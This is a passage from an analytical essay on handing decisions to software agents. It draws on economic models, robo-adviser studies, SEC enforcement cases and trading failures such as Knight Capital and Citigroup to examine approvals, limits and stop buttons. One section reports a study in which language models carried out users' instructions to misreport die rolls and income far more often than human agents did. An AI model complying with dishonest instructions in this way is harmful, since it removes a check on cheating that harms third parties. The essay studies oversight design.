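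In their model, both the principal and the agent look into a set of possible projects, and each may or may not learn which is best. A principal who has learned this picks her own favourite. If she hasn't but the agent has, she approves the agent's favourite, because anything she chose blindly would probably be worse. If neither knows, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*, minus the cost of her own research,

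where *B* is the value to her of her best project, *E* the chance that she is informed and *e* the chance that the agent is. The last term, α, measures how well their interests fit. It is the share of *B* that she gets, on average, from the agent's favourite.

Suppose a user wants an agent to pick a home insurance policy, and the best one for her is worth $100 more than having no policy. The agent learns enough to have a favourite 90% of the time, and its favourite is worth $60 to her on average. She is busy and has only a 10% chance of working out which policy is best. She will then choose for herself in 10% of cases, approve the agent's choice in 81%, and have no policy in the other 9%, which gives her an expected payoff of $58.60. If she gave up the final say and could only make suggestions when the agent had no favourite, her expected payoff would be $55, so her formal authority is worth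 $3.60.

If she does enough reading to have an 80% chance of knowing the best policy, keeping the decision gives her $90.80 before counting her time, against $62 from handing it over, so the veto is now worth $28.80. In general, its value is *Ee*(1 − α)*B*. The veto only matters if she and the agent have each identified the policy they would choose and those policies differ. The reading raises her payoff by about $32, so if she values the time it takes at more than that, she should skip it and approve whatever the agent suggests.

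On this view, a user who clicks "approve" without reading isn't necessarily being careless. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue as a loss of attention, but an alert user with too little time would also approve most requests without reading them. Adding more prompts doesn't help her if she has no more time, because she must spread the same attention over more decisions. Approving without reading makes sense only as long as the agent's proposals are better on average than taking no action, and she may not notice when that stops being true.

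Urgency has the same effect as overload. Aghion and Tirole mention thesis examiners who get involved only once they receive the finished thesis, and then usually have to accept it. A user is in much the same position if she first hears of a holiday booking when the agent asks for her card details and the fare is about to expire.

One of Aghion and Tirole's main arguments for delegation probably doesn't carry over to AI. They expect employees to put less effort into finding good projects if the boss is likely to overrule them, so giving up the veto encourages initiative. There is no obvious reason why a software agent would search less thoroughly because its user might say no. Their other main argument, that delegation helps to keep employees who care about certain decisions, doesn't seem to apply to software either. The remaining argument is that delegation saves the boss's time and attention,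 which they describe as a scarce, unpriced resource.

Aghion and Tirole's account of which decisions to hand over is still useful. A principal should be more willing to delegate when little is at stake for her or when she can trust the agent to want what she wants. Companies often leave purchasing and manufacturing to their divisions but keep advertising and union bargaining at headquarters, because mistakes in those areas affect the whole firm. Aghion and Tirole also expect a principal to keep decisions she already knows a lot about. Similarly, a user might let an agent choose printer paper but keep decisions that affect her brother, because she knows far more than the agent does about what would hurt him.

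They also describe a middle course, in which the agent acts without approval and the principal can stop the activity later at some cost. If cancelling a hotel costs $60, she will accept a room worth $20 less to her than the one she wanted, but not one worth $200 less. This arrangement saves her from checking every booking in advance, but it fails for anything she can't reverse, such as an email the landlord has already read.

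### What people gain by handing over

The models treat the user's time as a cost, and for many errands it is the main one. Suppose checking an action takes a minute, which the user values at 30 cents. One action in a hundred is bad, and she catches half of the bad ones (both figures are invented, and real catch rates depend a good deal on what the prompt shows). Each check then has a 1 in 200 chance of preventing a bad action, so it is worthwhile only if a bad action would cost her more than $60. By this measure she should check a flight but not a grocery order. Users who approve their groceries one item at a time lose time and gain very little protection. Investing is one area where people have let software make decisions for years, and where the gains can be measured.

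Disabled people face a different trade-off. Filling in a form may take an hour or be impossible for someone who controls a computer with eye movements, or for a blind person using a booking site that doesn't work with a screen reader. Without an agent, they may have to ask a relative or carer for help or leave the task undone. An agent can offer more privacy and independence than having a sister read one's bank statements and type one's messages, even if it sometimes gets things wrong. A rule that made every agent ask for approval at each step would burden these users the most, since each prompt takes them longer to answer. The same difficulty makes it harder for them to check what the agent has done, so they have more to lose from a biased one. An agent that asks rarely, reads its questions aloud and lets the user undo things would probably serve them better than one that asks constantly.

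People also defer for reasons they would stand by. Someone who spends too much at the end of the month may set up an automatic transfer to savings on payday so that they don't have to decide each time. Another may ask an assistant to hold any message to an ex-partner until morning. Both serve their considered view better by weakening the veto they would have when tired or angry. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, this kind of deference wouldn't count as disempowering, because the user chose the arrangement knowing how it works, can end it later and is content with the results.

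The conclusion is less clear when the user never learns the results. The saver can check her balance, but someone who lets an agent answer her friends' messages may be content only because nobody has told her how the replies sound.

### When the act expresses the user's values

With some acts, it matters who does them. An apology is valuable partly because the person bothered to write it, so a well-phrased one from an agent with standing permission to "keep things friendly" isn't quite an apology. The user can't simply compare the agent's choice with her own and accept a small bias in exchange for saving time, because making the choice herself was part of the point.

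People may also ask an agent to do things that they wouldn't do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a game long used to study cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls and reported each result, earning as many cents as the number they reported. Honest reports would earn them 35 cents in total, while reporting ten sixes would earn them 60.

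In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. Depending on their group, those with a program instructed it by writing rules ("if the die shows 2, report 2"), choosing one of three sets of example reports for it to learn from, or turning a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half chose to delegate, whichever kind of instruction was available, and they behaved much like those in the first study.

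| How participants reported | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing rules for a program | 75% |
| By choosing example data | 50% |
| By setting a goal on a dial | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the lowest figures to people's wish to see themselves as honest. Cheating threatens that self-image less when people can turn a dial towards profit without spelling out how to cheat. This can't explain the drop from 95% to 75%, which the researchers hadn't expected, because someone who writes a rule to report every two as a six knows what she is asking for. The false report may feel less like her own lie simply because a program makes it.

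The 15% figure needs some care because the size of the drop probably depends partly on the dial. Only the "maximize accuracy" setting counted as honest, so participants who moved the dial one notch away from it counted as partial cheats, though they may not have seen themselves that way. Relabelling the ends of the dial didn't change the results, and the main findings also held when the researchers looked at the reported rolls instead of sorting people into groups.

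People don't usually instruct AI assistants with a dial, either. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and by the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. That is close to the figure for written rules and far below the one for the dial. People asked humans and machines to cheat about equally often. In a fourth study, about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, people told machines to declare slightly less of the income than they told humans to (82.9% against 85.0%). These two studies give little sign that people save dishonest requests for AI.

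The larger difference was in how often the agents complied. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, though they were paid to comply. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die game. In the die game, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time. Köbis told Scientific American that with only their built-in safeguards the models were "very compliant with full dishonesty". A human assistant's reluctance is thus a further check on what people do through others, and people lose that check when they delegate to an agent that obeys more readily.

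A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on most of the models. The most effective warning prohibited misreporting in the specific task and came at the end of the user's instructions, which is hard to arrange in advance for every task. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones may refuse more often. But newer models weren't easier to restrain in this study, and the oldest, GPT-4, responded best to the warnings.

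The stakes were tiny, the participants were all American, and the games involved nobody they knew. By contrast, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Perhaps deciding in advance keeps players from reacting to each other's selfishness round by round. The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which people who could choose a human agent to share out money tended to pick the ones who would give away the least. So delegation seems able to make people behave better or worse, and some of its bad effects have nothing to do with AI.

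Whether the people who cheated in the die game were disempowered depends on what they valued. Some may have wanted the extra 25 cents and welcomed an easy way to get it. For others, the honesty they showed when reporting by hand may be closer to their values. If so, the dial led them to act against those values, even though the program wasn't biased. The experiments can't separate the two groups. But after both doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of participants in the later studies said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. This hints that some of the people who cheated were in the second group.

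Köbis and colleagues recommend that people always have the option not to delegate, perhaps as the default, and that designers avoid interfaces that make it easy to claim not to know how the machine will carry out an instruction. For example, a tenant might tell an agent to "get the rent rise halved". She could give that instruction with a clear conscience even if she would never type a false figure for a neighbour's rent herself, and the agent might then supply the false figure for her.

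## What do robo-advisers show about handing over decisions?

A robo-adviser is software that picks investments for a client and often buys and sells them. The first ones appeared after the 2008 financial crisis. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) puts the money managed by robo-advisers in the United States at more than $600 billion. Some robo-advisers only recommend trades, while others also make them, so researchers can compare the financial results of advice and delegated action in the same task.

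### From questionnaire to portfolio

*Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?* (Bianchi and Brière, 2026) studies a robo-adviser that a French asset manager offers to employees with workplace savings plans. The service follows the usual steps. Employees answer a questionnaire about their age, attitude to risk, knowledge of finance and how long they can leave the money invested. The software turns the answers into a risk score and a profile, such as "prudent" or "dynamic", and proposes a matching mix of funds.

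Markets then push the mix off target. Suppose a client has $10,000, with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds. If the shares gain 20% and the bonds stay flat, shares make up 64% of the portfolio, which is now riskier than the client asked for. Selling $480 of shares and buying bonds with the proceeds restores the original mix. This is called rebalancing, and it's the part of the job people tend to neglect.

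Services differ mainly in who has to act before a trade goes through.

| Service | What the client approves | What happens if the client then does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| An Indian broker's Portfolio Optimizer | Each batch of trades, with one click | The software makes no trades |
| The French savings-plan service | Each new mix of funds | The software sends an email alert if the mix drifts too far, but doesn't trade |
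| Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services in the US | A financial plan at the start | The software checks the mix every quarter and trades if it has drifted too far |

The Indian and French services act only after the client consents. Vanguard's clients instead give standing permission, and Capponi and colleagues suggest that "robo-manager" is a better name for this kind of service.

### Tools that wait for a click

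*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) followed clients of an Indian broker from 2015 to 2017. The broker's Portfolio Optimizer loaded a client's shares, used three years of prices to work out a better-balanced portfolio, and listed the trades needed to reach it. The client could then carry out all the trades with one click.

The clients who gained had put their money in very few companies. Those with one or two stocks roughly doubled the number they held, their portfolios fluctuated less, and their returns improved compared with the market. Clients who already held more than ten stocks traded more and paid more in fees, but their returns didn't improve.

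The optimizer also weakened some common biases. Investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, and this tendency shrank by about 30% after clients first used the optimizer. Their tendency to sell their best performers more readily than their middling ones shrank by about a quarter. Part of the improvement was automatic, because the trades the optimizer proposed didn't have these biases.

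Clients might have started using the tool because they were already planning to change their investments. To check this, D'Acunto and colleagues looked at days when the broker's staff phoned clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients who missed the call. Most of the results held up, but the overall fall in risk did not. The comparison isn't quite fair, because clients in the first group had to agree to use the tool as well as answer the phone.

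Bianchi and Brière also found gains in France, where clients stayed free to ignore the software. Clients who had been earning about 0.2% a year gained almost 6 percentage points after signing up, while those who had been earning 8.7% gained about 1.2 points. For younger, poorer and male clients, most of the gain came from how they rebalanced over time rather than from the first change of funds. (The data came from the records of Amundi, where Brière works.) But by November 2018, fewer than 15,000 of the roughly 647,000 employees offered the service had subscribed.

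The French data also show how much the questionnaire matters. Before the service arrived, women and men held similar proportions of shares. The software proposed fewer shares for women because their answers suggested less tolerance for risk, and women were also half as likely as men to sign up when it proposed more. Men ended up with higher returns than women, although the software took no account of gender. A service that trades automatically has to choose between the women's answers and their earlier investments and keep acting on that choice, but it's hard to say which was the better guide to what they wanted.

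### Letting the software trade

In *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, Rossi and Utkus (2024) studied more than 55,000 Vanguard clients who had managed their own investments before signing up for its robo-adviser between 2015 and 2017. The clients' median portfolio was worth about $408,000. A human adviser explained the plan to each client, and once the client accepted it, the software did the trading.

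The changes were large. The share of wealth in index funds, which track a whole market cheaply, rose from 46% to 81%. Foreign funds went from 11% to 31%, and cash fell from 19% to 2%. Expected returns dropped slightly, but risk dropped more, so the return per unit of risk improved by about 16%. Clients chose to sign up, so Rossi and Utkus treat the results as descriptive. Still, few of these people would have made such similar changes at the same moment by themselves. (Utkus worked at Vanguard until 2020.)

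Delegating raised clients' costs. The average annual charge on their funds fell from 0.23% to 0.10%, but Vanguard added a fee of 0.30% for the service. At those rates, someone with $400,000 would have paid $1,600 a year instead of $920. In return, they got a less risky portfolio and saved about six hours, which Rossi and Utkus value at roughly $450.

Those six hours came from clients watching their accounts less. In the month the service started, clients logged in on about five more days than before. The increase then shrank to one day and lasted about six months. After almost three years, they were logging in on 1.5 fewer days a month, a large drop compared with the average of 4.3 days for clients without the service. They kept opening the mobile app, which shows the portfolio's value at a glance but isn't built for looking into how the software invests. Rossi and Utkus think clients studied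 the software at first and stopped once they trusted it.

Checking only the balance may be a sensible use of time. However, a client who does this will notice a crash but miss a fee, a skipped trade or a poor choice of fund.

### Advice and automatic trading in one experiment

Clients of the Indian and American services differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026) instead ran an experiment for *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*. In 2022 they gave 742 people in the UK an imaginary £50 to invest over ten weeks, then paid 100 of them, chosen at random, the final value of their portfolios.

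The four investments were artificial. One resembled cash and lost 10% every week. Two others usually lost almost everything but sometimes nearly tripled. Their gains came at different times, so it was safer to hold them in equal amounts. The fourth looked attractive, but a mix of the other three paid more whatever happened.

One group invested without help. A second got weekly recommendations based on a test of their attitude to risk. For a third, the software carried out the same recommendations each week unless the participant overrode them. The loss in the table is the difference in value between the best portfolio for a participant's attitude to risk and the one they held, expressed as a guaranteed sum of money.

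| | No help | Recommendations only | Automatic unless overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss on £50 | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |
| Rebalanced in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Money in the inferior fourth investment | 14% | Just over 5% | Just over 5% |
| Held only the cash-like investment in week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Visited the site in week 10 | 36% | 42% | 56% |

Advice saved people £4.63 on average, and carrying it out automatically saved another £2.82. Advice alone kept most money out of the bad investment, but it did much less to make people rebalance. They seem to have put off small adjustments that added up over ten weeks.

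The figures for cash make the difference look somewhat larger than it is. In the later weeks, the software recommended that the most cautious participants keep 93% in the cash-like investment, so moving the last 7% there wasn't much of a mistake.

All of the £2.55 loss in the automatic group came from overrides, because the study defines the software's choice as the best one. People strayed further from its recommendations after a week in which every risky investment had lost money, and once the inferior investment became available. One participant emailed to say that the inferior investment was clearly the most attractive choice and that they would overrule the bot.

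This makes the veto look worse than it would in real life. Someone who overrode the software for a good reason, such as having misunderstood the test of their attitude to risk, would still have counted as making a mistake. If the software had been steering people into a bad fund, the same inertia would have kept them in it, and overriding it might have saved them money. The experiment shows that automatic action helps people carry out good decisions, but it can't show whether they would notice bad ones.

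The experiment also seems to contradict the Vanguard results, because people with automatic trading visited the site most. About two thirds of them came to check or confirm what the software had done. But the experiment lasted ten weeks, and Vanguard's clients also logged in more often for the first six months. The Indian clients went from logging in on about 10 days a month to 11, but their tool couldn't do anything until they logged in. So a short trial of a new agent may greatly overstate how closely people will watch it later.

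### How often should the software ask?

A robo-adviser has to question clients again from time to time because their circumstances change. Capponi and colleagues built a mathematical model of how often it should do so. If it rarely asks, it may miss a lost job or an inherited house. If it asks constantly, the answers reflect passing moods, because people say they can bear less risk after a bad month in the markets and more after a good one. Asking less often reduces this problem, since good and bad months partly cancel out over longer periods.

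A toy version of the model shows why there is a best interval. Suppose waiting *T* months adds *T* units of error from outdated information, while the client's mood adds 9/*T*. The total error is 10 when asking every month, 6 when asking every three months, and 10 when asking every nine months. The full model also has one best frequency, which is lower for clients who react strongly to the market and higher for those whose personal circumstances change quickly. Wealthfront, a US robo-adviser, has allowed clients to change their risk score only once a month, and suggested that anyone who tried to change it more than three times a year should find another manager.

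This problem differs from approval fatigue because a client may read the question carefully, answer honestly and still give an answer they would reject a month later.

The model is also relevant to when software should resist its client. People tend to want fewer shares in a recession, when shares often offer the best return for their risk. Capponi and colleagues suggest keeping the portfolio's proportions fixed through good and bad times as a compromise. That would suit a client who is only frightened, but not one who has lost their income and can no longer afford the risk. The software may not be able to tell which kind of client it has.

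### Harms that clients could not see

In June 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced a settlement with three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), their robo-adviser held part of each client's money in cash, and the firm's own analyses showed that this would earn clients less under most market conditions. From 2015 to 2018, the firm stated in its official disclosures that a disciplined investment method determined the amount of cash.

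As Retirement Income Journal reports, the SEC found that Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. The SEC's head of enforcement said the amount of cash "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make". The subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, and Schwab neither admitted nor denied the allegations in its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* (2022). Six days earlier, a California judge had dismissed a class action that clients brought over the service, as ThinkAdvisor (2022) reported.

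Clients could see the cash in their accounts but not why it was there, and the explanation they got was wrong. Asking them to approve each portfolio would probably not have helped, because holding some cash sounds prudent.

A second case concerned tax-loss harvesting, a service offered by Betterment, another US robo-adviser. The software looks for funds that have lost value, sells them and buys similar ones, so the client stays invested and can use the loss to reduce their tax bill. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) describes three ways clients got less of this service than they expected.

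| Problem | Accounts or clients that lost out | Approximate loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software scanned accounts every other day, not daily | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
| Undisclosed limits for clients who combined portfolios | At least 3,200 | $1 million | $310 |
| Coding errors switched the service off | At least 700 | $1.1 million | $1,600 |

Betterment cut back the scanning in January 2016 without telling clients. It still emailed them whenever the software made one of these trades, saying that the service worked for them "every day". The software also had two coding errors, one of which lasted almost three years. Betterment discovered both only after clients or their advisers asked questions. The company paid a $9 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

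A veto can't prevent this sort of failure, because the harm came from trades that the software didn't make and the client had nothing to refuse. To catch the problem, a client would have had to work out which sales should have happened and notice that they were missing.

In July 2018, Betterment also changed its contract without notice, adding that it didn't guarantee how often it would harvest losses. It expected clients to find such changes by rereading the contract on its website. For part of the period, it couldn't produce accurate records of who had switched the service on. Without accurate records of a standing permission, neither side can show what the client agreed to.

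Clients who delegate can also lose the power to act. On 24 June 2016, the morning after the UK voted to leave the European Union, Betterment suspended trading for a few hours while markets were falling. The pause may have spared some clients from selling at poor prices, but anyone who had decided to sell had to wait.

### Where the law draws the line

European regulators decide whether a firm is managing a client's portfolio by looking at whether the client has to act on each trade. Under MiFID II, the EU's main investment law, a firm manages a portfolio if it uses its own discretion under a mandate from the client. The European Securities and Markets Authority applies this definition to services that copy another trader or execute trading signals automatically. If the client doesn't have to act on each trade, the firm is managing the portfolio, even if the client chose whom to copy. The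 UK's Financial Conduct Authority takes the same view. If the client must approve every trade, the service isn't portfolio management, though it may still count as investment advice.

A firm needs authorisation to manage portfolios. It must find out about the client's knowledge, finances, goals and ability to bear losses, and make only suitable investments. It must report regularly and can't keep commissions from the providers of the funds it picks. EU rules also require it to tell a retail client when the portfolio has lost 10% of its value since the last report. Firms that give personal advice must check suitability too, while those that only carry out a client's orders have lighter duties. Capponi and colleagues note that robo-advisers in the US have a legal duty to act in the client's best interest.

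These rules assume that a firm has agreed to manage the money. It's less clear who the manager is when someone gives a general-purpose agent the password to their brokerage account and tells it to "invest this sensibly".

### From portfolios to errands

Robo-advisers have an easier job than general assistants. They buy and sell a limited set of funds, and if they get the proportions wrong, they can usually correct them later at some cost. Their goal is also measurable enough for Lambrecht and colleagues to calculate exactly how much money mistakes cost. Nobody can calculate this for a letter to a landlord, and no standard questionnaire measures how much a tenant would risk to save $50 a month.

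People put off small, repetitive jobs even when they have good advice, and this is the robo-adviser finding most likely to apply to AI assistants. An agent that pays bills on time or renews a prescription could help in the same way as automatic rebalancing. The case for delegating is weaker when the right action depends on something the user hasn't told the agent, because a user who doesn't step in will let a mistake through as easily as a correct action.

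Hidden conflicts of interest could carry over to AI assistants too. An agent that books hotels might favour those that pay its maker a commission, and a user who gets a good room may not notice. The SEC could demand Schwab's internal analyses and Betterment's records, but a user who suspects their assistant of overlooking cheaper hotels would have to repeat the search they had delegated.

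## What do automated trading failures show about warnings, limits and stop buttons?

Vanguard's robo-adviser checks a client's portfolio once a quarter, which usually leaves time to correct a mistake, but trading software at banks and brokers can send hundreds of orders a second. When this software fails, regulators' reports describe in detail which safeguards worked. These reports cover only failures, so they are better evidence of how safeguards fail than of how often they work.

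### Knight Capital: seeing the problem without being able to stop it

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, faulty software cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the regulator's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

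The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the program's features, Power Peg, in 2003 but had left the code on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. In July 2012 it installed replacement code that reused Power Peg's "on" switch. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

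When the market opened, customers' orders turned on Power Peg on the eighth server. It kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customers' orders had already been filled. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back.

From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system sent a group of staff 97 emails that could have warned them of the problem. The emails named the program and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

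Once trading began, senior staff did notice unexplained positions piling up in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. On average, Knight was adding about $2.5 million of unwanted positions every second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have taken effect almost at once. (It might also have interrupted ordinary business on other days, since the account held several kinds of positions.)

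Knight's technicians then looked for the cause while the program went on trading. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which turned on Power Peg on those servers too.

A stop button should therefore work for someone who doesn't yet understand the fault. If an agent starts sending strange emails, its user needs to be able to cut off its access to the mail account before finding out why it sent them.

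### The flash crash: an instruction with no lowest price

Unlike Knight's software, which did something nobody had asked for, a selling program in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 did what its user had told it to do. American share indices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes that afternoon and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated together, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their report.

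At 2:32 p.m. a large fund company, which others later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It set a program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The whole sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this kind, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

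Trading volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, the program will sell 2,700, even though no new buyer has appeared. High-frequency traders did something similar on the day, trading more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds just before prices hit bottom but buying only about 200 more than they sold.

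How much the program contributed is disputed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, pointed out that the program made up less than 9% of volume while it ran and less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. More than half its selling took place while prices were rising. Waddell & Reed also argued in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily. Both companies had an interest in minimizing the program's role, but CME Group's account of the timing fits the official one, in which the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. The low share of volume is less convincing, because much of the other volume came from the same contracts being resold repeatedly.

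Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the full record of orders and built a simulation in which a large sale in an already nervous market could cause such a crash. They found the official explanation consistent with the data and thought it highly unlikely that Navinder Sarao had caused the crash. US authorities had accused Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to it by placing orders he never meant to be filled. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, offer suggestive evidence that the trouble began when traders stopped buying in one market while selling in another, a practice that normally keeps prices in line. They add that such a breakdown can be extremely costly for a large seller.

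The program may therefore have been only one of several causes. But on any of these accounts, it kept selling into a collapsing market because its instructions didn't tell it to stop if prices collapsed. A confirmation prompt probably wouldn't have helped, since "sell 75,000 contracts at 9% of volume" accurately described what the company had chosen. An agent told to "sell my bike by Friday" has the same problem if its owner never mentions a lowest price. Either the owner needs to think of the exception when giving the instruction, or the agent needs to ask.

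The crash also involved two kinds of automatic stop. At 2:45:28 the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. CME Group and the official investigators say the pause gave buyers time to return. Aldrich and colleagues do not settle whether the pause caused the recovery, because at about the same time late reports of off-exchange trades began to be labelled as delayed, which may have reassured traders.

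Many trading firms also had systems that paused automatically when prices moved too far. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but when many firms stopped buying at once, some shares had almost no buyers left, and a few traded for a penny. So a stop can be safe for its user and still harm other people who rely on the activity continuing.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one pop-up

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion across 349 stocks.

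Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the bank a total of about £62 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader checked the order's value, but in a box that relied on a price feed that was down. The software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other boxes showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

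A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings were for "hard blocks", which a trader can't override, and the rest were for "soft blocks", which a trader can override. Without scrolling down, the trader chose "Override soft warnings" over the only other button, "Cancel all". The warning about the size of the whole order was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing prices.

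A final prompt then displayed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell. The trader still clicked "OK", so the hidden lines don't fully explain the error.

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pop-up with 711 warnings | The trader overrode all the soft blocks |
| Final prompt with the total | The trader clicked "OK" |
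| Hard limits on each stock ($2 billion or 200 million shares) | They cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Hard limit on the whole order | London had none, though New York had had one since 2013 |
| Checks for missing data and closed markets | They rejected 7 orders worth $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | They halted 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| Staff who monitored alerts | They didn't warn the trader |
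| Cancellation by the trader | It ended the selling after $1.4 billion of trades |

Neither regulator explains why the trader clicked through both prompts, but approval fatigue is a plausible reason. The PRA reports that after an incident in 2020, a trader said the limit pop-up appeared often because of problems with data and price limits. That same year, the bank's auditors found that nobody was monitoring traders' overrides. Experiments are better than accident reports for finding out which prompts people read.

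The hard limits stopped far more of the order than the warnings did, but they left large gaps. One limit was set at $2 billion per stock, so hundreds of huge orders could still get through, and Citigroup later cut it to $250 million. A limit on the whole order, like the $4 billion one in New York, would have cancelled everything. Another control, which halted trading in a stock when its price had moved by 15%, stopped only eight orders. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% at the start of the pandemic in March 2020 and hadn't reviewed it since.

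Slow trading also helped, because the software was due to spread the sales over the rest of the day and had sold only a small part of the total when the trader cancelled about 14 minutes later. But an index of European shares still fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The trader finally noticed the problem on a screen that showed how much the trading book stood to gain or lose if share prices moved. The trader expected a net bet of about $1.1 billion on shares rising, but saw a fast-growing bet of $800 million on shares falling. The people whose job was to watch for such errors were less successful. A desk that was covering for absent colleagues received 284 alerts about large orders, but its staff were phoning around the bank and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team emailed that desk 20 minutes after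 the trader had cancelled the order.

The lesson for users of AI agents is to set a few firm limits that block clearly wrong results, because they may not read a longer list of warnings. Seeing the outcome, such as the new bank balance or the number of files left in a folder, may also help them catch a mistake they missed while approving the steps.

### Warnings, limits and stops

Citigroup's pop-up required a person's consent before the system acted, while Knight's software kept running after the emails were sent unless someone intervened. Both were warnings because they depended on a person to read them and respond.

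A hard limit automatically blocks an action. A throttle limits speed, such as the number of orders a program may send per minute. A stop ends activity already under way, and a person or a program can trigger it. A "kill switch" is a stop that cancels everything outstanding at once.

| Control | Attention needed at the time | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Someone must read it, understand it and act | As fast as that person | People ignore it or click through it |
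| Hard limit | None | Works before the action takes effect | Someone may set it too high or leave it out |
| Throttle | None | Works once actions come too fast | A single harmful action can still get through |
| Manual stop | Someone must notice the problem and decide to stop | About 14 minutes at Citigroup and 45 at Knight | It can't undo what has already happened |
| Automatic stop | None | Works as soon as its condition is met | It may interrupt something useful |

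Automatic controls need attention too, but people can give it in advance, when they aren't under pressure. These controls can also fail without anyone noticing. The PRA reports that in May 2021, after a bug had turned off a check for duplicate orders, Citigroup's software generated more than a million orders for a single stock at about 600 a second. The disabled check sent no alerts. The exchange spotted the problem first, and the bank took another 18 minutes to stop the orders.

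Regulators require several of these controls together. In the US, the SEC's 2010 market access rule requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that exceed preset financial limits, have a mistaken price or size, or appear to be duplicates. A broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

This rule already applied to Knight in August 2012, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). Before the accident, Knight had listed its controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but it hadn't considered what would happen if the program that sent the orders went wrong. Its chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying, because of an unnoticed drafting error.

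The MiFID II rules that the FCA lists require firms using trading algorithms to set advance limits on the price, value and volume of trades and on the number of messages their software sends. Firms must also test systems before using them, monitor trading as it happens, and have a kill switch that immediately cancels all orders not yet carried out. After the flash crash, US regulators introduced a trial scheme that paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five.

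### Where the comparison with personal assistants fails

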